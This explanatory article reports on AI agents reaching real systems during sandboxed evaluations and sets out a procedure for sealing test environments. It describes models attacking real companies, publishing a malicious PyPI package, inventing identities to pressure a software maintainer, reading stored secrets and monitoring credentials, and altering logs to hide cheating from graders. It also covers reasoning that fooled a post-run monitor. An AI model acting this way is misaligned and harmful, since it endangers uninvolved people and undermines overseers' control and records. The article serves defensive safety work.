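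In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, attacked the real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the company as real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the attacks.

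In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no other cases of similar severity.

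Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate does not measure the risk of leaving an environment online, because many of those runs may never have had a working connection. Anthropic does not say how many did.

### A test with intended internet access

UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models across two simulated networks. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The model makers' cybersecurity filters were off.

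In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but writes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

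No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. The virtual machines held, but they did nothing to protect people on the internet.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended internet access | None directly; packages through a shared server | None | Open |
| Route to real systems | Flaws in the shared server | A connection left open by mistake | The permitted connection |
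| First detection by the tester | Alert about attacks on internal systems | Search of old transcripts | Alert about unusual outgoing traffic |
| Delay | 11 days after internet access on 8 July | About seven months for the earliest case | Up to 3 days |

### Why impossible tasks raise the risk

An agent that can complete its task the intended way has little reason to look for another. If that way is blocked, a persistent agent starts trying whatever else it can reach, including ways around the sandbox's restrictions.

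OpenAI's evaluation provides the clearest evidence. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Some of the 198 may be very hard but possible, and agents probably also spent longer on them. OpenAI found that agents used the message board more when they were allowed more reasoning.

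Training can strengthen the habit, because an agent rewarded for an answer it obtained by probing the environment becomes more likely to probe again. OpenAI found that such probing increased during one of the training runs behind its research model. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), researchers trained a model on 80 faulty environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it did so more than the same model before this training.

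In AISI's case, faulty prompts in some runs led agents to believe that there was no solution within the permitted scope. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed, so seemingly impossible tasks were only part of the cause.

A small mistake can make an ordinary coding task impossible. In the running example, the developer might ask for a package that is available only from GitHub but leave GitHub off the allowlist. The agent may look for a copy elsewhere, write a fake version or search the sandbox for another connection. The developer can avoid this by telling the agent to stop and report if it cannot install the package.

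### Why false statements about the environment raise the risk

Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access. When Claude did reach real websites, it therefore had reason to conclude that they were part of the simulation, and the task required it to attack a simulated company. The prompts also did not define which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if a mistake with the network gives the agent access. The statement would then be false, and an agent that discovered this would have no instruction about what to do.

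Instructions cannot force an agent to comply, but the evidence suggests that they can help. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

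### Faulty configuration or misaligned behaviour

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In an alignment failure, a model does not act as its developers intend. Anthropic argued that the models had pursued only the assigned task, had received false information and had used access that had been left open. It also pointed out that the newest of the three models had stopped when it identified its target as real.

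By September, Anthropic had changed its view and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but separate copies of the model were much more likely to identify the system as real when shown the same tool results without the rest of the run. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue, and that the model was reckless about possible harm. The newest model's decision to stop may also have been luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

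Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) reached a similar conclusion about their own incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which repeated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

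OpenAI accepts both explanations. It calls the behaviour misaligned but attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages between agents. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic gave similar accounts of what went wrong, even though one sandbox had been broken and the other left open.

Tests that give different models the same set-up are the best evidence that the model matters. In a simulated version of a misconfigured capture-the-flag task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, because a model may give the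 same excuse in a real environment.

In AISI's original tests, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These figures support the same conclusion, but more weakly, because some agents built on what earlier agents had left behind.

Both explanations can be true, because the configuration determined whether an agent could reach real systems and the model's behaviour determined whether it attacked them. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended, but also that Claude should behave properly when other protections fail. For someone who runs a sandbox but did not train the model, the practical rule is the one in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

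### A procedure for each run

The steps below follow the practices Anthropic now asks its outside testers to adopt, with additions based on the other incidents. Someone using a coding agent for everyday work needs only a light version, but should repeat the network check after every change to the sandbox or its allowlist.

#### Verify the network

The tester should start the sandbox as the agent will receive it and run a short script inside. The script should try to contact an outside server that the tester controls, first by domain name and then by IP address, and both attempts should fail. The script should then try to contact the model, and this attempt should succeed. The tester should also check the outside server's log, because a message can reach the server even if the sandbox receives no reply.

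This test would have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's case, but OpenAI's sandbox could have passed it, because the network controls did block direct connections. The tester therefore has to list every service the sandbox can reach and find out what each service can reach. A package server should be able to contact only the registries it needs. Agents should not be able to write to it, and one run should not be able to read anything another run has left there.

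OpenAI now controls network access in two separate layers, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster of machines, so a mistake in one does not open the network.

#### Keep keys outside

The model key should stay in a proxy outside the sandbox. Any other credential a run needs should be unique to that run, because a shared one gives every agent the same access and makes it hard to tell which agent used it.

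The credentials for the monitoring system need the same protection. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

#### Test the sandbox under supervision

Anthropic recommends having the model that is about to be tested look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A person watches closely, the internet is off, and this check ideally runs inside a second sandbox.

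A few failed attempts to break the sandbox are weak evidence that it holds. If an agent finds a certain flaw once in every 1,000 attempts, 20 trial attempts would miss it 98% of the time. In an evaluation with 5,000 runs, though, an agent would almost certainly find it at least once. Anthropic therefore advises testing at length before large evaluations.

A developer with an ordinary coding agent can skip the escape test and check only that a program in the sandbox cannot read or change dummy files outside the workspace or contact a forbidden address.

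#### Confirm that the task is solvable

Someone should complete the task by the intended route, in the final environment and with the agent's own tools and network rules. A solution that worked on the developer's laptop is not enough, because the laptop has internet access. This check would have shown that the spreadsheet task depended on Google Drive.

Some research tasks have no known solution. For these, the agent should be allowed to finish without one, for example by reporting what it tried, and the grader should not reward an answer obtained outside the permitted scope.

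#### State limits as instructions

The prompt should name the permitted targets, actions and network destinations. For the running example, it could read: "Work only in the project directory. Install packages only from the configured index. Do not contact any other system. If you cannot finish within these limits, stop and report what is missing." Fictional companies in a test should have names and web addresses that no real organisation uses.

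#### Monitor the run and stop it

AISI's staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the agents had begun taking unsanctioned actions three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, and nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. AISI is adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

A monitor must be given the permitted scope, or it cannot tell an allowed attack on a test machine from an attack on a stranger's. It should also give more weight to the agent's actions than to what the agent writes about them. Anthropic ran several monitors on its three main incidents. The new monitors that block actions during a run caught the behaviour reliably, and Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. But a monitor that read the model's reasoning after the run missed the malicious PyPI package, because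 it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated.

The tester should decide before the run who can stop it and what happens if that person does not answer. At OpenAI, staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. A small team is safer with a simple rule that any unexpected connection ends the run and a person decides whether to restart it.

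#### Keep the evidence

Logs should go to storage outside the sandbox during the run (see the sections on browsing records). OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automatic graders. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors used.

The tester should save the network settings and the results of the network check with each transcript. Anthropic had to work out months later which runs might have been online, and missed some. If an incident occurs, responders should copy the affected storage before they rebuild anything, as OpenAI's responders did with Artifactory on 5 July.

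### Sealed tests and live tests

A sealed test may make a model seem less capable than it is, because real attackers use public tools and look things up, which a model without internet access can't do. It also cannot show how an agent treats real strangers, and an agent that correctly concludes it is in a simulation may act differently elsewhere. AISI's researchers observed deception of real people that they had not expected and might never have designed a test for.

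Live access puts those strangers at risk without their consent. The software maintainer in AISI's case and the companies in Anthropic's had no part in the tests, and most could not have known that an agent was involved.

The risk extends beyond tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases from other evaluations and from the company's use of Claude. The model submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the earlier incidents.

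*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped giving agents live web access in its internal evaluations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI no longer provides open internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests, and its staff must now justify it for each evaluation.

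The tester can provide much of the realism inside the sandbox by supplying the necessary tools and the saved pages or website copies described earlier. OpenAI now bars high-risk runs from all direct and indirect internet access, allowing only a cached service when a task requires it. Data can still leave through a cache that fetches new pages on request, so for the riskiest runs the cache should contain only pages saved in advance.

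Tests of a model's ability to attack systems should therefore stay sealed, even if the results understate what some models can do. A live test is easier to justify for an ordinary web task, such as finding a page in a package's documentation. The agent can do this without logging in, and a proxy can refuse requests that submit data. If the task has to change something on a real site, the tester should use a test account and get the site owner's permission.
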